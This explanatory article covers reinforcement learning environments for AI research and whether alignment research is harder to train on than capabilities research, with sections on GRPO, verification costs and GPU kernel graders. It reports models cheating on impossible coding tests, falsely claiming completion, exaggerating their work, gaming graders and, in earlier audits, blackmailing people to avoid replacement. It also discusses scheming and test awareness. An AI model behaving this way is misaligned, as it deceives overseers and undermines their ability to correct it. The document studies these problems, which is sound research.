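# Reinforcement learning environments for AI research tasks in capabilities and alignment work

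## What a reinforcement learning environment is and what a research task needs to become one

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training AI systems by trial and error. A system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that behavior that earned a high score becomes more likely. Game-playing programs learned this way long before language models did. The current wave of RL training for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, began in 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Developers have since applied the method to office software, web research and AI research.

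AI research is a special case because a system that does it well can help build its successors. The work divides roughly into capabilities and alignment. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks, or cheaper to train and run. Alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. A common argument in AI safety is that AI systems are much easier to train on capabilities research than on alignment research, so AI will speed up the building of powerful systems before it helps make them safe. The strength of this argument depends heavily on how the training works.

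### From task to weight update

An RL environment has a set of tasks, a workspace in which a model attempts them, and a procedure that turns each attempt into a number, the reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built one out of a chore that anyone who trains models will recognize: working out why a training job failed. Each of their 1,877 synthetic tasks shows the model a broken configuration, some performance summaries and excerpts from the logs. The model has to reply with a fault code, any quantities it computed along the way, and corrected settings. A program then recomputes the right values and gives partial credit for each part. Such a program is an automatic grader. (In other environments a second AI model does the scoring.)

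Training is a loop. The software picks a task, and the model makes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each rollout. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that what it did in the higher-scoring rollouts becomes slightly more likely and what it did in the lower-scoring ones slightly less likely. The updated model then moves on to the next tasks.

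*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a rule for what the agent gets to see. Partial observability matters because the state includes the answer key, if one exists, and the model should not be able to see it, although it does see logs and files.

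A leading update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares rollouts of the same task with each other. For each rollout it computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and pushes the weights toward rollouts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Four attempts at one task might come out like this:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
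|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero in the last row.) The model learns nothing from four failures or four successes, even though the grader made no mistake, because all four scores are the same. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 to 45 percent of training batches gave no usable signal for this reason when models of up to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems.

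*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a large training run for an open model with 106 billion parameters. Each step used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts apiece, or 4,096 rollouts, and took about 25 minutes on 480 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. That is roughly three minutes of GPU time per rollout, including both the attempt and the weight update. For programming problems, the grader ran up to 15 tests on each solution, with more than 4,000 isolated workspaces open at once. The training rule assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so every word in a long attempt gets the same credit or blame. This is tolerable for a puzzle, but in a research project with two hundred decisions, a single number gives little information about which decisions were good.

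### Training, benchmarking and search

Developers can also use the same environment without reinforcement learning. If they record the scores but don't update the model's weights, the environment is a benchmark, and Senghaas and colleagues use the same code for training and benchmarking. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. They quote a startup employee who estimated that requests for training were perhaps ten to twenty times as common as requests for benchmarking. Some labs also save the successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and needs only one good attempt per task.

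Search is the use that people most often confuse with training. In search, a model with fixed weights repeatedly tries to beat the best score so far. The coding-education site freeCodeCamp describes one such setup, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch: an agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes, reads the score, keeps or undoes the change, and starts over, about twelve times an hour. The training script may be better after a night of this, but the agent is no more skilled than before. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) criticizes evolutionary search systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve for the same limitation, since their underlying model never learns from what the search discovers, and it turns such a search into an RL environment.

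*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary RL, where people keep the trained model, from search, where they keep the solution. The paper's own method blurs this distinction because it updates the model's weights while working on a single problem, with an objective that favors the one best attempt over a good average. According to the paper, a model trained this way may do badly on most attempts as long as it sets a record once. A record-breaking kernel or training recipe is therefore weak evidence that any model has learned to do research, even if some weights were updated along the way.

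### Which tasks belong to which field

Typical capabilities tasks include rewriting a GPU kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the chip) to run faster with the same output, changing a training script so that a model reaches a lower prediction error in a fixed time, and diagnosing failed training jobs.

In alignment work, a researcher might try to find out what is wrong with a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave, or look for a way to make a model less deceptive without making it less capable. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A method is scored by the share of the performance gap it recovers,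 from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call such a problem outcome-gradable, meaning that a measurement fixed in advance can score the result, and they say that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable.

Some capabilities research can't be graded easily either. For example, nobody has a quick way to score whether a new model design will still be an improvement when the model is a hundred times larger.

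Some work belongs to both capabilities and alignment research. A method for learning more from unreliable labels would help people supervise very capable systems and would also improve chatbots that learn from customers' ratings. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on data about which chat replies people find helpful. Work against reward hacking, where a model gains reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, also belongs to both fields, because reward hacking is a safety problem and makes companies lose money.

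### What a task needs before a model can learn from it

People usually say that a research task must be verifiable to become an RL environment. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy calls for an environment that can be reset, allows a great many attempts, and rewards each one automatically. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check correlates closely with quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei also equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an RL environment. That goes too far in the everyday sense of "verify", because an expert can verify a result by spending a week replicating it, and the task would still fail Wei's requirement that checking take seconds.

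Both lists cover little about the model's starting ability, the supply of tasks, or what happens after training. Trainability is a broader concept. It describes how well a task can supply rewards that take few resources to produce and are frequent, informative and hard to game, so that training on them improves the intended skill.

Most discussions start with an automatic score, but plenty of research has none. Experts may disagree about whether a result is good, or agree and be wrong. Even when a score exists, it may be slow to compute. In machine learning, testing an idea often requires training a model, which takes five minutes in autoresearch and up to two hours per run in the weak-to-strong experiments.

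The model also has to succeed occasionally. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 independent rollouts will contain no successes about 72 percent of the time, and a group of 64 will contain none about 27 percent of the time. Even the groups that do contain a success provide a weak training signal, because, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out, the update then depends on one or two attempts that happened to work.

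The training-failure environment shows that a model can learn almost nothing from RL even when the grader is free, instant and exact. Sagtani and Garg trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 60 steps of RL, and its score on the hard tasks rose only from 0.309 to 0.325. Training the same model to imitate correct answers raised its score to 0.828. Adding RL after that gained another 0.22 of a percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. They hypothesize that RL added so little because the remaining errors were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not mastered, three attempts got identical scores, which gave GRPO nothing to compare. The study was tiny, using under $10 of computing, and a bigger model or a longer run could well give a different result.

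Variety matters as well as quantity. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small reasoning environments, each with a program that generates problems and another that checks answers, and discarded environments that were trivial or impossible. For the same total number of problems, spreading them over more environments gave better results. This approach suits puzzles, but research problems rarely come with a program that generates them. Cost also limits variety. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, which trains agents to operate computers, observes in *UI-Mate* (2026) that data production favors tasks that are cheap to set up, so short tasks in a single application accumulate while long workflows remain rare.

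A score is also a measurable proxy for what one cares about, and in training a model will learn to exploit any gap between the two. An early version of the training-failure tasks leaked answers through details in the prompt, and a crude keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on it. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to such exploits is the most important quality of an environment, and that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. One known exploit in coding tasks is to look up the fix in later versions of the same project. *UI-Mate* has a program inspect the computer's final state, because the record of the agent's actions doesn't establish whether the job was done. This prevents some exploits, but it doesn't help if the final state is itself a poor proxy.

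Last, the skill has to carry over to real work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Research results can also fail to transfer. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training setup, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents had found the method by search, with no change to their weights, so this shows a method failing to transfer rather than a trained skill. But an agent trained on the score from the original experiment would still have been rewarded for that method.

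### The price of a reward

These conditions explain why training on research requires much more than being able to judge it. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 1,000 research tasks, runs 10 rollouts on each, and goes through the set 10 times, which requires 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 rewards. In the same example, a GPU costs $2 an hour and an expert costs $1,000 a day.

| What produces the score | One score | 100,000 scores |
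|---|---|---|
| A program, one second of GPU time | $0.0006 | about $56 |
| An experiment, half an hour of GPU time | $1 | $100,000 |
| An expert, one day | $1,000 | $100 million |

Paying an expert $1,000 for a careful opinion of a finished piece of research is normal. But 100,000 such opinions would take one person about 400 working years, and training would have to wait for them because each update depends on the scores before it. The table leaves out the cost of the attempts themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 25,600 rollouts for about $500, including training, or two cents each. Compared with that, a one-second score costs almost nothing, a half-hour score costs fifty times as much as the attempt being scored, and a day of an expert's time is too expensive except as an occasional check.

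Developers can try to extend expert judgment, for instance by training a model to predict it, but the prediction is then the proxy, so gaming is again a concern. The middle row matters at least as much. Research whose result is known only after someone has trained a model belongs in that row or a higher one, and this includes much of capabilities research as well as alignment research.

So it is not obvious in advance which kinds of research models can be trained to do. It is also unclear whether capabilities research is easier to turn into RL environments than alignment research. Even if it is, AI won't necessarily learn to do capabilities research first, since models also pick up skills from demonstrations and from training on other tasks.

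## Arguments that alignment research gives poorer training signals, and the replies

People who expect AI to learn capabilities research before alignment research usually start from a difference in how researchers judge their results. Capabilities researchers can often check a numerical score, while alignment researchers often have to interpret indirect evidence and may still disagree afterwards. Some arguments based on this difference are about judging research and others are about training AI on it, so a good reply to the first kind may not answer the second.

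### Numbers, experiments and debate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, researchers mainly ask whether a precise measurement improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its result and what that interpretation predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single number, but they can test their opinions with further experiments or mathematical checks. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor mathematical checks are available when people need to evaluate the work, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

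Only the available checks count here, however abstract the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, because mathematics and measurements could test it. Both fields of AI research contain some of each kind:

| How people evaluate it | In capabilities research | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Lowering a model's prediction error | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests |
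| Normal science | Explaining why a new training method works | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Planning how to build much more general AI | Working out how a system that doesn't exist yet might deceive its developers |

The worry about alignment then goes like this:

1. Developers can automate a kind of work more easily if they can tell good output from bad.
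2. People are bad at evaluating conceptual research, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy suggest.
3. Alignment research includes more conceptual research than capabilities research does.
4. So alignment research as a whole is harder to automate.

This argument is mainly about evaluating work. Carlsmith connects it to training by pointing out that developers can train directly on an evaluation signal. Evaluation is also useful without such training, because developers who can recognize good work can keep adjusting a system until it produces some.

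Carlsmith accepts the worry for conceptual research and is fairly optimistic about the rest. A lot of alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and people can evaluate these experiments about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The experiments are easier in some ways, because researchers can look inside a model and rerun a test at computer speed, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Companies want to automate drug research, product design and business strategy, where good work is also hard to define, so they have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem.

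Carlsmith thinks this reassurance has limits. Companies might automate AI research first and get to biology only much later, when AI systems are already dangerous. Mistakes can also have very different consequences. If an AI's bad advice ruins a training run, the developer can start another, but if people rely on a bad argument that a powerful system is safe, they might not get a second chance.

The comparison with normal science gives more reason to think that alignment research can be judged than that AI models can be trained on those judgments. Biologists have a good record of separating sound results from unsound ones partly because rival laboratories spend years trying to repeat them, which is far too slow for training rewards. But this is just as true of capabilities research that can't be reduced to a number, so the two fields differ less than the argument requires. Carlsmith mentions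 one advantage of conceptual research, which is that nobody has to wait for an experiment before giving feedback. Carlsmith also found the AI models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, although philosophy has no answer key, so poor evaluation evidently doesn't rule out progress.

The categories also overlap more than the table shows. Experimental science often depends on conceptual thinking, especially when someone has to notice that a measurement doesn't measure what everyone assumed. Suppose a model answers honestly in 98 percent of test conversations but has learned to recognize the test. Repeating the test will only confirm the 98 percent. To discover the problem, someone has to think of that possibility and design an experiment to check it.

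Carlsmith's definition can handle this case, since an experiment can check the idea once somebody has it. Training is harder, because a grader also has to score the reports that miss the idea. If a model raises an objection, an expert or a further experiment can often establish whether it is sound. If the model reports no problems, the grader would have to know about every problem the model missed. Similarly, in capabilities research, developers can test a model design that an AI proposes but not whether the AI overlooked a better one. Overlooking a better design usually only reduces efficiency, though, while overlooking a flaw in a safety test could allow a dangerous system to pass.

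For training, it may be more useful to drop the three categories and ask how hard it is to verify progress on a particular task, which is a matter of degree.

### Fuzzy tasks and the errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses a scale of this sort. It takes the scale from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. In crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

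Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses very well and can give a model good feedback. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard-to-supervise tasks. For example, 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, so a model trained on physicists' approval in 1880 would have learned the same mistake.

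The paper assumes that the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Its main argument works even if no AI tries to sabotage anything:

1. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Alignment researchers therefore measure proxies, such as answers on honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models.
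2. Deciding what a proxy result implies about the property that matters is a fuzzy task, and people make systematic mistakes on it.
3. Training on human approval teaches a model to produce whatever people approve of, including their mistakes.
4. So AI systems that learn in this way will produce alignment research with errors that reviewers tend to miss.

The argument concerns both judging and training, because reviewers who can't recognize an error also can't teach a model to avoid it.

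Human researchers make systematic mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research would be worse, partly because of optimization pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a body of research, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain.

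| | Errors | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 26 | 9 | 17 |

The research has become much better, and reviewers miss fewer errors in total. But they now miss about two thirds of the errors that remain, up from about a quarter, so a clean review is weaker evidence than it was. The total number of undetected errors would rise above its earlier level only if something else changed too. The AI might produce ten times as much research, which would bring the missed errors to 170, or training might teach it to make weak arguments more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues expect much more research, and they think optimization could make errors harder to spot over time.

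They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an AI might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could read the name. Future alignment solutions might also depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The paper cites tests by AI companies from April 2026 as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29 percent of samples. These results show that models sometimes fake success instead of reporting failure. They are little evidence of a difference between the two fields, because capabilities research depends on code at least as much as alignment research does.

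### Adding up evidence that shares a weakness

A developer eventually has to combine many research results into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be wrong even when each result is correct, because the results may depend on the same assumption.

A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of them twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds in favor of safety by 2 ten times over, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. Even after seeing the results, the developer thinks there's a 10 percent chance that the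 theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability is back at 50 percent. The overall probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent, roughly fifty times the first estimate.

Using AIs as researchers could make this worse, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share blind spots. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they come from different backgrounds and compete with each other.

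Correlated evidence affects training only if developers want to train models to make overall assessments from many studies, for which they would need many past cases with known outcomes. A model can learn to design a good experiment, or to analyze one correctly, without combining ten papers. Correlated evidence is therefore a serious problem for deciding whether to release a powerful model, but a smaller one for turning everyday alignment tasks into environments.

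Capabilities researchers also rely on proxies and shared assumptions. They test ideas on small models and hope they will work on large ones, and they use benchmark scores to predict whether customers will like a product. They usually find out when they are wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on finding out in time, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

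### When the direct test would be a catastrophe

Charlie Griffin, their colleague at the institute, builds a separate argument on this difference. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and feedback that is safe to collect. For example, giving a new drug to patients is the direct way to learn whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but much less informative.

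For capabilities, Griffin imagines a developer who wants to train an AI to be economically productive. The AI could try to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company by any legal means. Each step makes the feedback more direct. The financial and legal risk also rises, but gradually, and an irresponsible company could get some feedback even from the last step. Work that is hard to score can still get feedback indirectly. Nobody knows how to score a document about company culture, but its effects may eventually show up in profits. Likewise, a good idea in capabilities research should eventually raise a benchmark score.

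The direct way to test whether a method aligns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is to build one and see what it does. A failure could be catastrophic, and nobody could then use the result to correct the training. The safe alternatives are indirect, and Griffin doubts that it is wise to optimize for research that merely looks good to human evaluators.

Griffin's argument has two premises. The first is that training on outcomes requires feedback that is reasonably safe and direct. The second is that capabilities research has such feedback, while alignment research may not. If both are true, developers will have more trouble automating alignment research than capabilities research, even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle. The argument is mainly about training, but it also applies to judging finished methods, because nobody can safely run the final test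 on those either.

A company can ultimately judge its capabilities research by the revenue it brings in, and at the scale of an economy, people could look at the output of chips and electricity. Alignment has no equivalent measure, so people have to judge whether a system is aligned, and they may be wrong.

Revenue is a poor reward for training, however. A company gets one figure per quarter, which depends on thousands of decisions and on what its competitors do. Carlsmith similarly argues that slow feedback on business strategy makes training slow and leaves developers with few data points. Griffin also concedes that rewards may be sparse in capabilities research and thinks this problem affects capabilities and alignment research more equally.

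Revenue helps in a different way, by letting developers check their proxies. If a model's coding score goes up but programmers cancel their subscriptions, the company learns that something is wrong with the score and can build a better environment. Alignment researchers have no safe way to get this kind of feedback on systems far more capable than people. This makes their environments harder to correct over time, but it doesn't mean that alignment tasks can't have automatic scores.

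Part of Griffin's contrast also comes from how the terms are defined. In a footnote, Griffin says that the distinction between capabilities and alignment here refers to the difference between getting what one can measure and getting what one wants. This makes capabilities research easier to measure by definition. If alignment research instead means the work that alignment researchers do, the contrast is weaker, because much of that work concerns existing models, and people can safely observe whether those models lie or cheat.

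How much this helps depends on two points of disagreement that Griffin identifies: how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's models, and whether AI will improve gradually or in sudden jumps. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can test their methods repeatedly while mistakes are still survivable. After a large jump, they could no longer safely find out that a method has stopped working.

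### How much of alignment researchers can already measure

Leike expects gradual progress. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic used automated auditing to measure its models' alignment. An AI auditor tries to get a model to misbehave in an invented scenario, for example by threatening to shut it down, and another AI judges what the model did. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available at the time.

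By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added a modest amount of training data aimed at this type of behavior, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of such behavior in the tests was essentially zero. Leike concludes that the models' awareness of being tested has some effect on their behavior but doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests, the model became both less aware of being tested and less misaligned.

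Leike lists other parts of alignment research that have usable measurements, including weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave to AI agents. Researchers can also test safeguards against a misbehaving AI by having another AI attack them. For other problems, they could write detailed grading criteria and refine them until they are hard to game.

This replies directly to the claim that alignment research has no automatic scores. It is a weaker reply to Griffin, as Leike acknowledges. Leike says researchers still work on alignment in "easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. With superhuman models, they would be optimizing a score they don't fully trust on work they can't check. Leike's answer is that people only need an AI that does alignment research as well as they do and that they have good reason to trust. That AI can then take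 on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Since its work would be at a human level, human experts could still read it.

Leike also names fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, as a possible bottleneck. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve the supervision of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike suggests collecting examples of good research taste for models to imitate. He also suggests letting AI systems try a large number of ideas, including bad ones, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments.

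Repeating an experiment catches accidents and coding mistakes, but not a wrong assumption that every copy of the model shares, which is the same problem of correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that tasks that seem crisp involve many small fuzzy decisions. For example, an AI that tests another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to present the results. Reviewers would have trouble separating these decisions from the rest of the work and checking them all.

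Leike adds that taste takes up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating everything else would still help enormously. If decisions that require taste take 5 percent of the time and AI does all the other work instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast, and people would spend all their time on those decisions. That gain would be enormous, but capabilities research would get a similar one from the same engineering tools. AI might also take over more of the decisions in capabilities research, if models can learn from benchmark scores which ideas work.

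### Which skills the two fields share

The overlap in engineering skills is central to *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organization Forethought. Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work by what it produces. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are aiming for. Conceptual research involves trying to work out what they should aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system better aligned, for instance by inspecting its training environments for flaws or monitoring it during training.

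Cotton-Barratt argues that empirical alignment research needs very nearly the same skills as capabilities research. An AI agent that can find the training method that most improves a coding score can probably also find the one that most improves an honesty score. If developers automate capabilities research, they will get automated empirical alignment research at around the same time, even if nobody builds special environments for it. Conceptual alignment research will be harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

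This argument is partly about training signals, but its main premise is about skills. If it is right, comparing the number of environments in each field is a poor way to predict what AI will be able to do.

The conclusion depends heavily on where Cotton-Barratt draws the line between conceptual and empirical work. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks and other measurements as conceptual, but says that in practice it is closely tied to empirical alignment research and is often the hardest part. Leaving out this part makes it less surprising that the rest resembles capabilities research. The division is still useful because it suggests what could go wrong. Developers may soon have huge numbers of AI agents that can improve any alignment score they are given, but too few scores worth improving. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks people should work on specifying better targets and sees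 little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research.

### From better training signals to an order of learning

The arguments so far mostly concern whether alignment research is harder to judge or to train on. The claim that AI will therefore learn capabilities research first needs several more steps. In full, it looks like this:

1. AI models improve mainly at the kinds of tasks that developers train them on with reinforcement learning.
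2. Developers can build good environments for much of capabilities research and for little of alignment research.
3. Developers will build and use the environments that are available.
4. Training in these environments makes models better at real capabilities research, beyond the training tasks themselves.
5. The skills that models gain this way don't carry over to alignment research, and models don't pick up the missing skills in some other way.
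6. So AI becomes good at capabilities research before it becomes good at alignment research.

The first step has some support, since Barber and Denain describe RL environments as central to how the leading labs train their models. But models also learn from text, demonstrations and human ratings. The second step is plausible for conceptual work but doubtful for experiments that already have a score. The third step is the easiest to believe, because companies can make a lot of money from faster AI research.

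The fifth step is the weakest. Researchers in both fields write code, launch training runs, read logs, find bugs and decide whether a difference between two results is more than noise. A model that learned these skills from experiments on speed would very likely be able to use them in experiments on honesty. Leike reported that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and could run many standard experiments mostly on its own. That doesn't establish which training gave the model these skills, but most of them are ordinary engineering skills, which a model could learn from many kinds of programming tasks.

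Transfer is much less certain for judgment. Some people in the industry hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually improve fuzzy work too, and Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this view. Writing is a natural example, because models do it well even though no program can verify an essay. Bowkis and colleagues don't find the example convincing, because readers can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so developers could train on human feedback or on criticism by AI models. Models may therefore have learned to write well from training on writing, with no transfer from mathematics or code. Developers need transfer to tasks where human feedback is misleading, and on those tasks it is also hard to tell whether any transfer has happened.

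A model may also have a skill but not use it when nobody can check the result. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes models that exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems and stop before they have finished. According to the post, this happens mostly on larger, more difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. These are one organization's impressions of models that companies have since replaced. If the pattern persists, though, a model that does excellent engineering on capabilities tasks could be careless on alignment tasks that require the same engineering.

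Even if skills learned on measurable tasks transfer to alignment research, they could transfer late. Carlsmith considers the possibility that developers will train AI on measurable tasks until its general abilities are good enough for everything else. This might require much more powerful systems than automating conceptual work directly would, and those systems could be more likely to scheme. A six-month delay may be tolerable when capabilities are improving slowly, but disastrous when AI is rapidly building its own successors.

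AI could also learn to do capabilities research before alignment research for reasons that have little to do with grading. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, and that AI gets better at tasks when developers put effort into them. If companies spend a hundred times as much on training models to do capabilities research as on training them to do alignment research, the models will probably learn capabilities research first, even if alignment tasks would have made equally good environments. More money and more examples for alignment could then change the order, but they would help less if the obstacle is that nobody can tell whether the research is right.

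Developers could test the transfer premise directly by training one copy of a model on capabilities research, another on alignment research and a third on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty, then comparing all three on new alignment problems. Problems that only require raising a fixed score would mostly test engineering skills that both fields share. Problems in which the testers have planted a hidden flaw would test judgment better. An example is an honesty test that a model can pass just by recognizing that it is a test.

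## Training experiments on GPU kernel optimization

Kernel optimization may be the easiest part of AI research to score automatically. Several groups have used RL to make models much better at it, so at least some capabilities research can be turned into a working RL environment. But these groups had to keep fixing their graders, because models found ways to score well without optimizing the kernels.

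A GPU kernel carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, in thousands of parallel threads on the chip. Training or running a language model means launching kernels repeatedly. If the kernels take 20 percent less time, the same GPUs can do 25 percent more work. Much of the time goes into moving numbers between memory and processors. For example, suppose a model adds a constant to every number in a large table and then replaces the negative numbers with zero. Two separate kernels would each read the table from memory and write it back. A fused kernel does both in one pass, which halves the memory traffic.

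Few people can write such kernels well. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers needed about two years to adapt one important kernel, FlashAttention, to run efficiently on a new generation of Nvidia chips. Models also have few examples to imitate, because CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, makes up less than 0.01 percent of a large public collection of training code. RL is attractive because it needs problems and a grader but no expert solutions.

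### How a kernel gets its score

Most of the experiments use KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI models, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The grader then takes three steps:

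1. It compiles the new code.
2. It runs both programs on random inputs, typically five, and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance.
3. It times both programs over repeated runs and divides the reference time by the new time to get the speedup.

Chipmakers have started to supply ready-made tools for scoring kernels. AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?* (2026) describes a platform that compiles, checks and times kernels and exports the scores as rewards, although developers have to supply their own training software.

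A speedup means little unless the reader knows the baseline. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs operations one at a time and is fairly easy to beat. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, already fuses many operations, so it is much harder to beat.

Baronio and colleagues used this reward for their model, Kevin:

score = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time) if the kernel is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

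Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the model makes three attempts. The last column gives the GRPO advantage if these three are the whole group.

| Kernel | Time | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 ms | 0 | −1.08 |
| Correct but slow | 20 ms | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | −0.24 |
| Correct and fast | 5 ms | 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3 | +1.33 |

The incorrect kernel earns no reward for its speed. The slow kernel has a negative advantage here, but its advantage would have been positive if the other two attempts had failed. Baronio and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to kernels that only compiled or ran, and dropped the idea because the model then produced kernels that compiled but didn't work.

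### Kevin and a much larger successor

Programmers rarely write a fast kernel on the first try, so Kevin gets four turns per attempt during training. After each turn it receives the errors or timings and revises its code. The reward for a turn is its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the score after that, and so on. If the three kernels in the table were successive turns of one attempt, the first would get 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 ≈ 0.69, even though it was wrong, because it led to kernels with higher scores. Rewarding each turn separately gives the model more information than a single score for the whole attempt.

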